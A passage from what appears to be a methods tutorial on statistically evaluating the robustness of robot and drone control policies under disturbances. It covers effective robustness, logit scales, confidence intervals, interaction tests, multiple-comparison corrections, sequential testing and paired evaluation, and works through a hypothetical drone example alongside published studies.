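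LIBERO-MAX gives the share kept in two forms. The first divides the success rate with the event by the base success rate, which gives 57.7% for SmolVLA. The lowest figure is 57.2%, for a policy called Fast-WAM. The second is the share of base successes that also succeeded with the event, which is 43.9% for SmolVLA. The two differ because the first also includes the 287 cases that SmolVLA solved only in the event run. The second form is better for finding individual failures, but it counts every lost success as damage and ignores the gains. When the camera shifted, a policy called HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67. Its success rate barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%, yet by the second form it lost 9% of its base successes. Some of these losses were probably borderline cases, where any small difference could change the outcome.

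The timing of the disturbance also matters. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the original camera view, 12.4% when the camera moved partway through the task, and 1.3% when the view was different from the start. Progress made before the camera moved helped the robot finish. A drone that meets a gust after settling into a hover may have a similar advantage over one that takes off in the gust, so a report should state when the disturbance begins.

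### What earlier policies lead one to expect

When we rank policies by shifted success, drop or share kept, we assume something about how shifted success should depend on clean success. If we rank by shifted success, we assume that clean success should make no difference to it. If we rank by drop, we assume that one more point of clean success should bring one more point under shift. If we rank by share kept, we assume that shifted success should be a fixed proportion of clean success.

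Taori and colleagues instead estimated the relationship from data. They plotted the accuracy of 204 image classifiers on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones, and fitted a line to the 78 standard models, which had no special robustness training. On ImageNetV2, a re-creation of a standard test set, the line accounted for almost all the variation between those models. Many apparent robustness gains were no larger than the line predicted from better ordinary accuracy.

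Effective robustness is the distance above or below such a line:

ρ = shifted success − β(clean success)

where β(x) is the shifted success that the line predicts for a clean success of x. Taori and colleagues fit the line to logits instead of percentages. The logit of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, so it stretches the ends of the scale.

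Suppose the drone company has flown many earlier policies in both winds and fitted this line:

logit(gust) = logit(calm) − 2.5

Subtracting 2.5 from a logit divides the odds by e^2.5, or about 12.2. O succeeds in 90% of calm flights, or odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 12.2 gives 0.74 to 1, a predicted success rate of 42.5%. O's observed rate is 42%, so O is on the line. A's 97% in calm air is odds of 32.3 to 1, which become 2.65 to 1, a predicted rate of 73%, but its observed rate is only 41%. B's 92% is odds of 11.5 to 1, which become 0.94 to 1, a predicted rate of 49%, and its observed rate is 68%.

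A does about as well as O in gusts, but its effective robustness is −32 points because earlier policies with A's record in calm air would have flown much better in gusts. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because near the top of the scale a small change in the success rate in calm air changes the prediction a lot. The line would predict 66% success in gusts if A's true rate in calm air were 96%, and 80% if it were 98%.

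The fourteen policies in LIBERO-MAX are enough to try the method on published results. Fitting their success rates on the logit scale gives

logit(success with event) = 0.99 · logit(base success) − 0.81

and this line accounts for 97% of the variation in the logits. It predicts 13.7% for SmolVLA, 63.2% for π0.5 and 63.4% for DM0.5. Their effective robustness is then +1.3, +2.6 and −1.3 points. SmolVLA turns out to be unremarkable, since it lost about as much as the other policies would lead one to expect from its low base success. Strictly, a policy shouldn't help to set the standard for itself. A line fitted to the other thirteen predicts 12.3% for SmolVLA, which is still close to the observed 15.0%.

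### Why effective robustness needs a second number

Effective robustness compares a policy with others that have the same clean success, so a policy can score well because it does badly in clean conditions. A hypothetical policy C might succeed in 60% of calm flights and 30% of gusty ones. The line predicts 11% in gusts, so C's effective robustness is +19 points, the same as B's, even though C fails more often than the old policy in both calm and gusty flights.

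To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the change in shifted success that an intervention brings:

τ = shifted success with the intervention − shifted success without it

Compared with O, τ is +26 points for B, −1 for A and −12 for C. Taori and colleagues ask for both ρ and τ to be positive. A positive τ means the intervention helps under shift, and a positive ρ means success under shift is higher than clean success would predict. A policy with a positive τ and a ρ of zero may be well worth having, but it is a better policy in general, so its developer shouldn't advertise a robustness gain.

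In practice, the two numbers can have opposite signs. Taori and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50, a common network, that were trained to resist deliberately altered images. On a test of small changes between video frames, these versions had an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points. On average they were above the line, but the ordinary network was still right more often on the shifted frames.

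Stopping training early can have a similar result. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took image classifiers already trained on one large dataset, trained them further on another, and measured ρ after every pass through the new data. ρ rose and then fell, in some tests to zero, while accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images kept rising. A developer who kept the version with the highest ρ would have chosen a classifier that was less accurate on both kinds of image than later versions.

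LIBERO-MAX found that sensor noise sharply reduced X-VLA's success, then tested software that cleaned up corrupted images before the policy received them, with no retraining. In 300 cases, success with the noise rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, a τ of +7.0 points. Base success rose only from 66.7% to 67.0%, far too little to account for the improvement, so ρ rose by nearly 7 points under any plausible line.

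### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Percentage points are a poor guide to how much a policy has improved when success rates are close to 100%. *EffectWAM* (2026) reports that a new robot policy raised success on one group of standard LIBERO tasks from 98.0% to 99.2%. That is only 1.2 points, but it means 60% fewer failures. The gain in logits is 0.93, as large as a rise from 50% to 72%.

This ceiling effect can create a false robustness gain. If the clean test is so easy that two policies both score around 99%, it shows little of the difference between them. The disturbance makes the task harder and separates their scores, and the gap looks like robustness when it may be general skill. Logits help only a little, because they can't recover a difference that the clean test failed to detect. In 500 episodes, success rates of 98.0% and 99.2% mean 10 and 4 failures, so the prediction depends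 on a handful of episodes. At exactly 100% the logit is infinite and the method can't make a useful prediction. A better remedy is a harder clean test, such as a hover with a tighter position limit in still air.

The choice of scale also affects claims about interaction, the amount by which a gap changes from one condition to another. LIBERO-MAX varied how many actions X-VLA carries out before it observes the scene again. With 2 actions, its success rate is 21.9% in base runs and 10.8% with an event. With 16 actions, the rates are 60.4% and 39.2%. The loss nearly doubles in percentage points, from about 11 to 21, but in logits it is 0.84 with 2 actions and 0.86 with 16, so there is almost no interaction on that scale. On either scale, 16 actions is the better setting because its success rate is higher in both conditions.

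A lead can even grow in percentage points while shrinking in logits. Suppose policy D succeeds in 97% of calm flights and 60% of gust-heavy ones. Its lead over O grows from 7 points in calm air to 18 in gusts, but shrinks from 1.28 to 0.73 in logits. D also has a smaller drop than O and keeps a larger share of its calm-air success. Its τ is +18, but its ρ is −13, because the line predicts 73% success in gusts for a policy that good in calm air. An operator on a windy coast should replace O with D, but the developer still has no good evidence that D's training helped with gusts in particular.

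Neither percentage points nor logits are the one correct scale. Percentage points show how many more flights succeed, which is what matters to an operator, while logits often give a straighter line across policies of very different quality. A claimed interaction should therefore appear on both scales. B's lead over O passes this check because it grows from 2 to 26 points and from 0.25 to 1.08 logits. The comparison between A and B is safer still, because A leads in calm air but B leads in gusts, and no change of scale that preserves the order of success rates can remove that reversal.

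A plot with clean success on one axis and shifted success on the other lets readers make these checks themselves. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers built to withstand attacks, presents its results this way, with a reference line for the clean accuracy of ordinary models. It gives no combined score, on the grounds that any single number would hide part of the trade-off.

### Policies that learned from different data

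Fitting one line to all policies assumes that the clean test is equally familiar to all of them, and the results can mislead when it isn't. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. When the clean test came from ImageNet, the YFCC models had higher shifted accuracy than ImageNet models with the same clean accuracy, so they seemed more robust. When the clean test came from YFCC and the shifted test stayed the same, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. Models tend to do worse on a clean test that differs from their training data, so the line predicts too low a shifted accuracy for them and they appear more robust.

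Shi and colleagues' answer is to use a clean test for each kind of training data and predict shifted success from both:

logit(β) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here x and y are a model's success rates on the two clean tests, and the fit determines w₁, w₂ and b. Measured against this plane instead of a line, the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, fell from 6.0 points to zero over four shifted tests. The predictions also became more accurate. On one of those tests, which shows objects in paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the average error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3.

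Suppose the drone company trained A and most of its earlier policies in still air, but trained B in a light breeze. Calm air would then be less familiar to B, so the prediction based on its calm-air success rate might be too low, which could explain some of its 19-point advantage over that prediction. To check, the company could fly all its policies in both still air and a light breeze, and predict gust success from both rates. If B's advantage disappeared, B would be just as useful to an operator, because it would still succeed in 68% of gust-heavy flights, but the developer could no longer claim that B is better in gusts than its general skill implies.

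The method requires many models. Shi and colleagues used over 100 for each comparison on ImageNet-type tests, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The method also requires knowing every model's training data, which rules out models whose developers keep that private. The same concern applies to the line through the LIBERO-MAX policies, which learned from different robot and video data before their developers adapted them to LIBERO. A deviation of two or three points from that line is therefore weak evidence of anything.

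### With too few earlier policies

Few drone companies have dozens of old policies to fit a line to, and a line through two or three is nearly useless. The models also have to range from low to high accuracy, as Andreassen and colleagues point out. Developers can produce more policies by retraining the old method on less data. Taori and colleagues did this with between 1/2 and 1/32 of the original images, and the resulting classifiers were less accurate but stayed on the line.

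Saved copies from partway through a training run take less compute to produce, but they are reliable only in some cases. Andreassen and colleagues found that classifiers trained from random initial parameters stayed near the line throughout training, while those pretrained on another large dataset rose above it midway. Half-trained copies of pretrained classifiers would therefore set the line too high. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so a developer of control policies should check that the extra points fall on a line.

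If making more policies is impractical, the report should give clean success, shifted success and τ, and leave ρ out. A rough check is still possible using only the results of the old policy, O. Each row of this table shows the gust success predicted from those results for A and B, under a different assumption.

| Assumption | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Same gust success as O | 42% | 42% |
| Same drop as O | 49% | 44% |
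| Same share kept as O | 45% | 43% |
| Same loss in logits as O | 72% | 48% |
| Observed | 41% | 68% |

A falls short of every prediction, though by only one point in the first row, and B exceeds them all by about 20 points or more. If we ignore chance, the choice of assumption changes how far A falls short but makes little difference to B.

The true relationship might still be much steeper than any of these assumptions. B gained 26 points in gusts and 2 in calm air, a ratio of 13 to 1. Taori and colleagues found a relationship almost that steep on ImageNet-A, whose makers selected images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while stronger ones gained at least 8 points on it for each extra point on ordinary images. The way the images were selected caused this change in slope. If the drone company built its gust-heavy test from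 gusts that had crashed O, a slightly better policy could show a similarly large gain. If it chose the gusts without looking at O's failures, better flying in calm air is a poor explanation for B's 68%.

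## Is the difference in gusts larger than chance would produce?

In gusts, policy B succeeded in 68% of its 100 flights and policy A in 41% of its 100. The wind varies randomly from flight to flight, so the same two policies would get somewhat different counts if the company repeated the test. A confidence interval shows how much this random variation could have changed the result.

By the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), A's success rate is uncertain by 4.9 percentage points and B's by 4.7. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

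SE(gap) = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

The standard error is 6.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 27-point gap, from about 14 to 40 points. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true gap. The interval here excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good policies would produce a gap this large in fewer than 5% of tests. B is very probably better than A in gusts, though its true lead could be 15 points or 40.

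Suppose the company had flown only 20 gust-heavy flights with each policy, and A had succeeded in 8 and B in 13. The gap would be 25 points, almost the same as before, but its interval would run from about −5 to 55 points. B might be far better than A or slightly worse. If a report gave only percentages, the two tests would look equally convincing.

Readers can judge whether two policies differ by more than chance from the interval for the gap between their success rates. Some readers instead check whether the policies' separate intervals overlap, but that test is too strict. Success rates of 42% and 56% in 100 flights each have overlapping intervals of 32 to 52% and 46 to 66%, yet the interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 27.7 points, which excludes zero. The interval for the gap can be narrower if both policies flew through the same gusts and the tester compares matched cases.

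The formula is unreliable when a policy almost never fails or almost never succeeds. Some of Huang's policies did not crash in 50 flights, which gives a standard error of zero, as if their crash rate were known exactly. But a policy that crashes in 6% of flights still has a 4.5% chance of completing 50 without a crash, so the true crash rate could plausibly be almost 6%.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

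The power of a test is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Testers commonly aim for 80%. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with mean p̄, the number of episodes each policy needs is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false positives at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. A tester needs about 356 episodes per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes required. Detecting a gap as wide as the one between A and B takes only 53 episodes per policy.

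Tests on real robots are usually much smaller than 356 episodes. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene after every attempt. With 50 episodes per policy, a true improvement from 60% to 70% would reach significance only about 18% of the time. The observed gap would have to be at least about 19 points to be significant, so any significant result in the new policy's favour would show a gain nearly twice the true one, or larger. A very large gain in a small test may therefore come from a modest improvement and good luck.

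### "More robust" is a claim about two gaps

So far we have shown only that B is better than A in gusts. "B is more robust than A" says something else, that B's advantage is larger in gusts than in calm air. In calm air, B's gap to A is −5 points, with an interval from about −7 to −3. The interaction is the gap in gusts minus the gap in calm air:

27 − (−5) = 32 points

We get the interaction's standard error by squaring the standard errors of the two gaps, 6.8 and 1.2 points, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives 6.9 points, so the interval for the interaction runs from about 18 to 46 points. In logits, the interaction is 2.15, with an interval from about 1.4 to 2.9. The claim that B is more robust than A holds on both scales.

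The developer will probably also want to compare B with the old policy, O. B's lead over O grows from 2 points in calm air to 26 in gusts, an interaction of 24 points with an interval from about 10 to 38. In logits, the interaction is 0.83, with an interval from about 0.15 to 1.5. Both intervals exclude zero, but the logit interval only narrowly, so the evidence that B is more robust than O is weaker than the evidence that B is more robust than A.

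For A and O, the conclusion depends on the scale. A's success drops 8 points more than O's between calm air and gusts, but the interval for that difference is about −6 to 22, so chance could explain it. In logits, A's lead over O shrinks by 1.32, with an interval of about 0.6 to 2.1, which excludes zero. Either result would be truthful, but a report that gave only one would make the question look more settled than it is.

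The gust-heavy flights contribute 97% of the squared standard error of the interaction between A and B, so more flights in calm air would hardly narrow the interval. If the company kept its total of 1,000 flights per policy but flew 400 in calm air, 200 in moderate wind and 400 in gusts, the interval would shrink from about ±13.5 points to ±7.3. The company could still calculate the average for the original mix by reweighting the three success rates.

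Authors often skip the interaction test and write that a gain was "significant in gusts but not in calm air". Suppose a developer changes a policy and flies the old and new versions 100 times each in each condition. In gusts, success rises from 42% to 56%, a gain of 14 points with an interval from just above 0 to 28. In calm air, it rises from 70% to 81%, a gain of 11 points with an interval from −1 to 23. Only the gain in gusts is significant, but the interaction test shows that the two gains differ by 3 points, with an interval from about −15 to 21. This result gives no reason to think the change helps more in gusts.

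The mistake can also hide a real interaction. If a new policy is 9 points worse in calm air and 11 points better in gusts, and each gap has a standard error of 6 points, neither gap is significant. But the interaction is 20 points, with an interval from about 3 to 37, which excludes zero.

### "No significant difference" is not a tie

A and B each succeeded in 880 of 1,000 flights, so a test will find no significant difference between their averages. Their true averages could still differ, because the interval for the gap runs from about −2.6 to 2.6 points. A true difference of 2 points would mean 20 more failures per 1,000 flights, compared with the 120 that each policy had here.

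To establish a tie, the tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. A and B tie at a margin of 3 points but not at 2. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 6,800 flights per policy.

The error is more serious in a condition with few flights. A succeeded in 41 of its 100 gust-heavy flights and O in 42 of its 100, so a developer might write that A "matches" O in gusts. But the interval for that gap runs from about −15 to 13 points, so A could be much worse or much better than O in gusts.

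### What the Toyota study shows

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest careful comparisons of robot policies in clean and shifted conditions. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute trained a two-armed robot on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then trained it further on each test task separately (finetuning). They compared these finetuned policies with single-task policies, each trained only on demonstrations of its own task.

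The policies made about 1,800 attempts on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. Each policy made 50 real or 200 simulated attempts at a task in each condition, apart from a few missing simulated runs. On the real robots, the evaluators did not know which policy was running, and the policies alternated in random order, so neither the evaluators' expectations nor gradual changes in the laboratory should have favoured any one policy. In simulation, the shifts changed the lighting, background and cameras, and in some tasks also object textures or the number of irrelevant objects.

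Of 16 simulated tasks included in the broad training, the finetuned policies significantly outperformed the single-task ones on 3 in clean conditions and on 10 under shift. Barreiros and colleagues take this as one sign that finetuned policies are more robust. The counts differ for other groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Finetuned policy significantly better, clean | Finetuned policy significantly better, shifted |
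|---|---|---|
| Simulated, part of the broad training | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Simulated, new and simple | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated, new and complex | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Real, part of the broad training | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

(The last cell counts combinations of a task and a type of shift.) The count fell on the complex tasks because both kinds of policy rarely succeeded at them, and even more rarely under shift, which left little room for a significant gap. A rise or fall in the count therefore doesn't by itself show a change in robustness. When Barreiros and colleagues scored the share of steps completed, the finetuned policies were significantly better on 4 of the 5 complex tasks in both conditions.

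Counting significant tasks does not test for an interaction, because a small change in the gap can move many tasks across the significance threshold at once. Suppose all 16 tasks have success rates near 50% and the same true gap. With 200 attempts per policy and a simple 5% test, a gap of 6 points would be significant on 3 or 4 tasks on average, and a gap of 12 points on 10 or 11. The jump from 3 to 10 could therefore come from the gap widening by about 6 points, which may be a worthwhile gain in robustness but is much less dramatic than the counts make it look.

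The gap over all 16 tasks together is better evidence, and it also widened under shift. With about 3,200 attempts per policy in each condition and success rates near 50%, the interval for the change in the gap would be about ±3.5 points, so a widening of 6 points would be well beyond chance. The study's significance tests compare policies within one condition and don't test the change in the gap, but the pooled result supports the claim of greater robustness.

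Part of the widening may have come from a problem in clean conditions. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the finetuned policy succeeded in 33.5% of clean attempts, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. In 89 of the finetuned policy's 200 attempts, the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out, which Barreiros and colleagues did not see under shift. A deficit of 35 points on one task lowers the average gap over 16 tasks by about 2 points, so the gap would have widened somewhat under shift just because the robot no longer got stuck.

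### Episodes and training seeds

All the intervals so far describe particular trained networks, and leave out the differences that another training seed would make. Barreiros and colleagues write a method's chance of success as an average over the networks it could have produced:

p(success | data) = ∫ p_eval(success | w) · p_train(w | data) dw

Here w is the set of learned parameters in one network. The first factor is that network's success rate, and the second is the probability that training produces that network. The reported intervals cover uncertainty in the first factor but not the second, because training enough copies would have been very expensive. So the results for each task strictly compare two particular networks. A single lucky training run would affect the pooled result less, because each task had its own finetuned network and its own single-task network. However, all the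 finetuned networks started from the same broadly trained network.

Huang's fifty episodes per wind, ten with each of five networks, are therefore not fifty independent tests of the method. If the networks' true success rates have a standard deviation of s, and the tester flies m episodes with each of k networks, the standard error of the method's average success rate p is

SE = √(s²/k + (p(1 − p) − s²)/(km))

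More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose a method averages 68% in gusts and s is 10 points.

| Networks × episodes each | Standard error if all episodes were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10 | 6.6 points | 7.8 points |
| 5 × 100 | 2.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 1 × 100 | 4.7 points | 11.0 points |

The 500 episodes in the second row provide about as much information as 90 independent ones. For a fixed total number of episodes, it is better to train more networks and fly each one in fewer episodes, although training may take far more resources than flying.

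For the drone company, the operator and the developer need different intervals. The operator will fly the same networks that were tested, so the interval from 14 to 40 points is the right one. The developer wants to know whether B's training method is better than A's, but has only one network from each. If s were 10 points for both methods, the interval for the gap in gusts would run from about −4 to 58, and the difference would no longer be significant. This value of s is invented, and nobody can estimate the real one from a report with one seed per method.

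The remedy is to treat each network as one observation. If the developer trained five networks with each method, flew each 100 times in gusts and again found a gap of 27 points, the interval would run from about 11 to 43 points. To test the claim about robustness, the developer would calculate each network's drop from calm air to gusts, then compare the five drops of one method with the five of the other.

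Mistakes can also cause differences between training runs. After their tests, Barreiros and colleagues found that a coding error had rescaled some of the data for the broad training with the wrong values. In a smaller simulated rerun, correcting the error made little difference in clean conditions but improved success under shift. The error therefore probably weakened the evidence for their claim, but a similar error in another study could have supported a false one.

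### Testing many conditions

A report may cover dozens of disturbances, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good in 20 conditions and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Toyota study adjusts for the number of policies in each comparison but not for the number of tasks, so chance could easily explain one of the three significant clean results, but not ten significant results out of sixteen.

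The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two policies were equally good. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.25% to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on until one is above its threshold. That result and all those with larger p-values count as not significant.

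The gap between A and B in gusts has a p-value of about 0.007%, so it would remain significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for several hundred tests, whereas a result with a p-value of 3% would lose significance after a correction for only two. The correction has to count every condition the developer examined, even those left out of the report. If the developer chose gusts as the only comparison before testing, the gust result needs no correction.

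A study of circuit design shows how correction can create a misleading contrast. In *SLIC*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to adjust amplifier circuits step by step, using simulated measurements after each step. They tested it on 840 tasks with 35 circuit layouts from its training and on 240 tasks with six new layouts. The training rewarded both valid changes and good circuit performance. Their method scales these two rewards separately instead of together, which raised success by 6.2 points on familiar layouts (interval 4.2 to 8.3) and by 4.9 points on new ones (interval 0.1 to 9.7).

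After Holm's correction, the gain is significant on familiar layouts but not on new ones. The uncorrected interval for new layouts barely excludes zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 4.5%. At least one other comparison in the set was weaker, so the threshold for this one was 2.5% at most. (The paper gives the number of tests as 20 in one place and 18 in another, but this result fails either way.)

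Chance could explain the 1.3-point difference between the gains on familiar circuits and new layouts, since the interval for that difference, calculated from the published intervals, runs from about −4 to 6.5. In logits the gain on familiar circuits is about twice as large, roughly 0.43 compared with 0.21, but chance could explain that difference too. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that separate scaling helps only on familiar circuits. The interval for new layouts is wider largely because there were fewer tasks. The best estimate is that the gain carries over to new layouts, but the uncertainty is considerable and the result doesn't establish it.

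That uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. Xu and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks, treating the tasks as independent. But the 240 new tasks use only six layouts, and the main version of the method succeeded on 15.8% of tasks on one layout and 85.8% on another. Six layouts are a small sample of unfamiliar circuits, just as five networks are of what a training method can produce.

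The intervals also apply only to the networks that Xu and colleagues tested. Their tables give success rates such as 87.1 ± 0.7%, where the second number is the standard deviation over three evaluations, not over three training runs. In another experiment with a different language model, separate scaling raised success by 9.6 points on familiar layouts and 3.8 on new ones. This is more evidence that the method helps, because it comes from new training runs, but two pairs of runs are too few to estimate how much the benefit varies.

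### Stopping a test early

Trials on real robots are expensive, so testers like to stop when the answer looks clear, or add trials when a result is close. Both habits invalidate an ordinary test, which assumes that the number of episodes was fixed in advance. If a tester checks for significance after every 20% of the planned episodes and stops at the first significant result, comparing two equally good policies will produce a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Snyder and colleagues call adding trials to an unclear result a form of p-hacking, meaning a search for significance that makes false positives more likely.

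Sequential tests allow repeated checks by setting a stricter standard for stopping. In STEP, Snyder and colleagues' method, the tester first chooses the acceptable rate of false positives and the maximum number of trials. After each trial of both policies, the two success counts determine one of three decisions: the new policy is better, the old one is better, or continue. STEP sets the boundaries between these decisions so that the probability of a false positive across all the checks stays below the chosen limit. If the test reaches the maximum without finding either policy better, it is inconclusive. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

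STEP works only with success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the approach to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the total by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the total has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who wants a false-positive rate of 5% can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20.

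If ξ is fixed at 0.5 when comparing B with A in gusts, the total rises by 50% when only B succeeds, falls by 50% when only A succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. At the observed success rates, it would typically reach 20 after about 40 pairs of flights, less than half of the 100 pairs the company flew, although an unlucky start could make the test much longer.

N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only success or failure. Some of that reduction comes from using partial credit, which changes what is being tested, because a policy that completes more steps on average doesn't necessarily finish the task more often.

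These tests compare two policies in one condition, but a tester could adapt N-SCORE to the interaction. Each round would have four flights, one by each policy in each condition. The first score would average B's result in gusts with A's in calm air, and the second would average A's result in gusts with B's in calm air. The expected difference between the two scores is half the interaction, so a total of 20 would show that B's advantage is larger in gusts.

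A tester comparing many policies has to account for both repeated checks and multiple comparisons. Fourteen policies form 91 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each pair to about 0.05%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each comparison a share of the permitted 5% and, once a comparison is decided, passes its share to the others. The tester can give larger starting shares to pairs that seem easy to separate, perhaps based on simulated results. As long as the tester sets the shares before the trials begin, a bad guess slows the test but doesn't raise the error rate. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier methods with the same protection against error.

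A test that stops early tends to overstate the gap between two policies, even when it correctly identifies the better one, because it is most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap in the leading policy's favour. A report on a sequential test should therefore state the stopping rule and the maximum number of trials, and a buyer who needs to know how much better B is in gusts should ask for more flights after the test has stopped.

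## Did both policies face the same gusts?

The intervals around B's 27-point lead over A in gusts are valid only if the two policies flew in equally difficult wind, apart from chance differences. If the company tested A on a rough day and B on a mild one, the weather caused some of the lead, and more flights in the same conditions would narrow the intervals without removing that bias.

Suppose the gust-heavy class mixes sharp gusts, in which a policy succeeds 30% of the time, with slow ones, in which it succeeds 80% of the time. If one copy of this policy meets 30 sharp gusts in 100 flights and a second copy meets 70, their expected success rates are 65% and 45%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of gusts, because the policies are identical. The same imbalance could hide a real gap of about that size if the better policy met more of the sharp gusts.

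Chance alone seldom produces such a lopsided draw. Snyder and colleagues give the example of two equally common conditions that turn up 55 and 45 times in 100 trials. That split would move the success rate here by only 2.5 points, which the ordinary interval already accounts for. A larger imbalance usually has a cause that the interval doesn't account for, such as a changed simulator setting or a different test day. The simplest protection is to decide in advance how many cases of each kind every policy will get.

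Starting states can matter as much as gusts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting states. The first policy succeeded in 72% of attempts and the second in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the states. From the other two, the first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 5 of 10. If a tester had started the first policy only from the three easy states and the second only from the two hard ones, the scores would have been 100% and 50%. Swapping the states would have given 30% and 100%.

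Similar scores can be just as misleading. Three of the group's bowl-pushing policies succeeded in 64%, 67% and 68% of attempts, but the bowl's starting positions differed between policies. One of the three may be clearly better than the others but have had harder starting positions.

### Paired evaluation

In a paired evaluation, both policies attempt the same cases. The tester first lists the cases, and each entry fixes the drone's starting position, tilt and velocity, the seed that generates the turbulence, the time and size of any discrete gust, and the seed for the sensor noise. If the policy makes random choices, the list should fix those too, as *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) does in its tests of robot policies. Each kind of randomness needs its own generator, because otherwise a policy that draws one extra random number changes all the wind that follows.

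Each policy then attempts every entry, and the tester records the outcomes case by case. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* matches its flights in this way, down to the sensor noise. Suppose A and B flew the same 100 gust-heavy cases, with the same totals as before:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 35 | 6 | 41 |
| A fails | 33 | 26 | 59 |
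| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

In 61 cases the policies had the same result, which gives no reason to prefer either. The other 39 are discordant pairs, in which one policy succeeded and the other failed. If A and B were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and we would expect each policy to win about half of them. B won 33 and A won 6. McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is:

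χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (33 − 6)² / 39 ≈ 18.7

Here b is the number of cases in which only B succeeds, and c is the number in which only A succeeds. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 18.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0015%. The formula is an approximation. With fewer than 25 discordant pairs, *When One Step Is Enough* calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. With 25 or more, it subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which would give 17.3 for the drones.

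Pairing also changes the interval for the gap. With n shared cases, the standard error is

SE(gap) = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n

This comes to 5.6 points, compared with 6.8 without pairing, so the interval for B's lead narrows from 14–40 points to about 16–38. The company would need about 145 flights per policy to get the same precision without pairing. The interval for the interaction between A and B also narrows, from 18–46 points to about 21–43, even if the company pairs only the gust-heavy flights.

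Pairing narrows the interval here because the two policies tend to fail in the same gusts. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 53 discordant pairs instead of 39, and pairing would not narrow the interval. If they tended to fail in different gusts, the paired interval would be wider than the ordinary one, and the ordinary one would be too narrow.

Readers can't recover the number of discordant pairs from two success rates. Totals of 41 and 68 could come from as few as 27 discordant pairs or as many as 91. McNemar's statistic is 27 in the first case and 8 in the second, so this gap is significant either way, but for smaller gaps the totals often aren't enough to determine significance. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, worked out similar limits for published claims to have beaten the previous best score. On LIBERO,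 the published averages were enough to prove significance for only 19.8% of the claims. A report on a paired test should therefore print all four counts.

Flying three times through each of 100 gusts still gives a sample of only 100 gusts. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) runs three pairs of attempts on every test scene and warns that McNemar's test may give p-values that are too small because it treats the pairs as independent. It instead uses intervals computed by repeatedly resampling whole scenes, keeping each scene's three pairs together.

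### When matching episode numbers hide different cases

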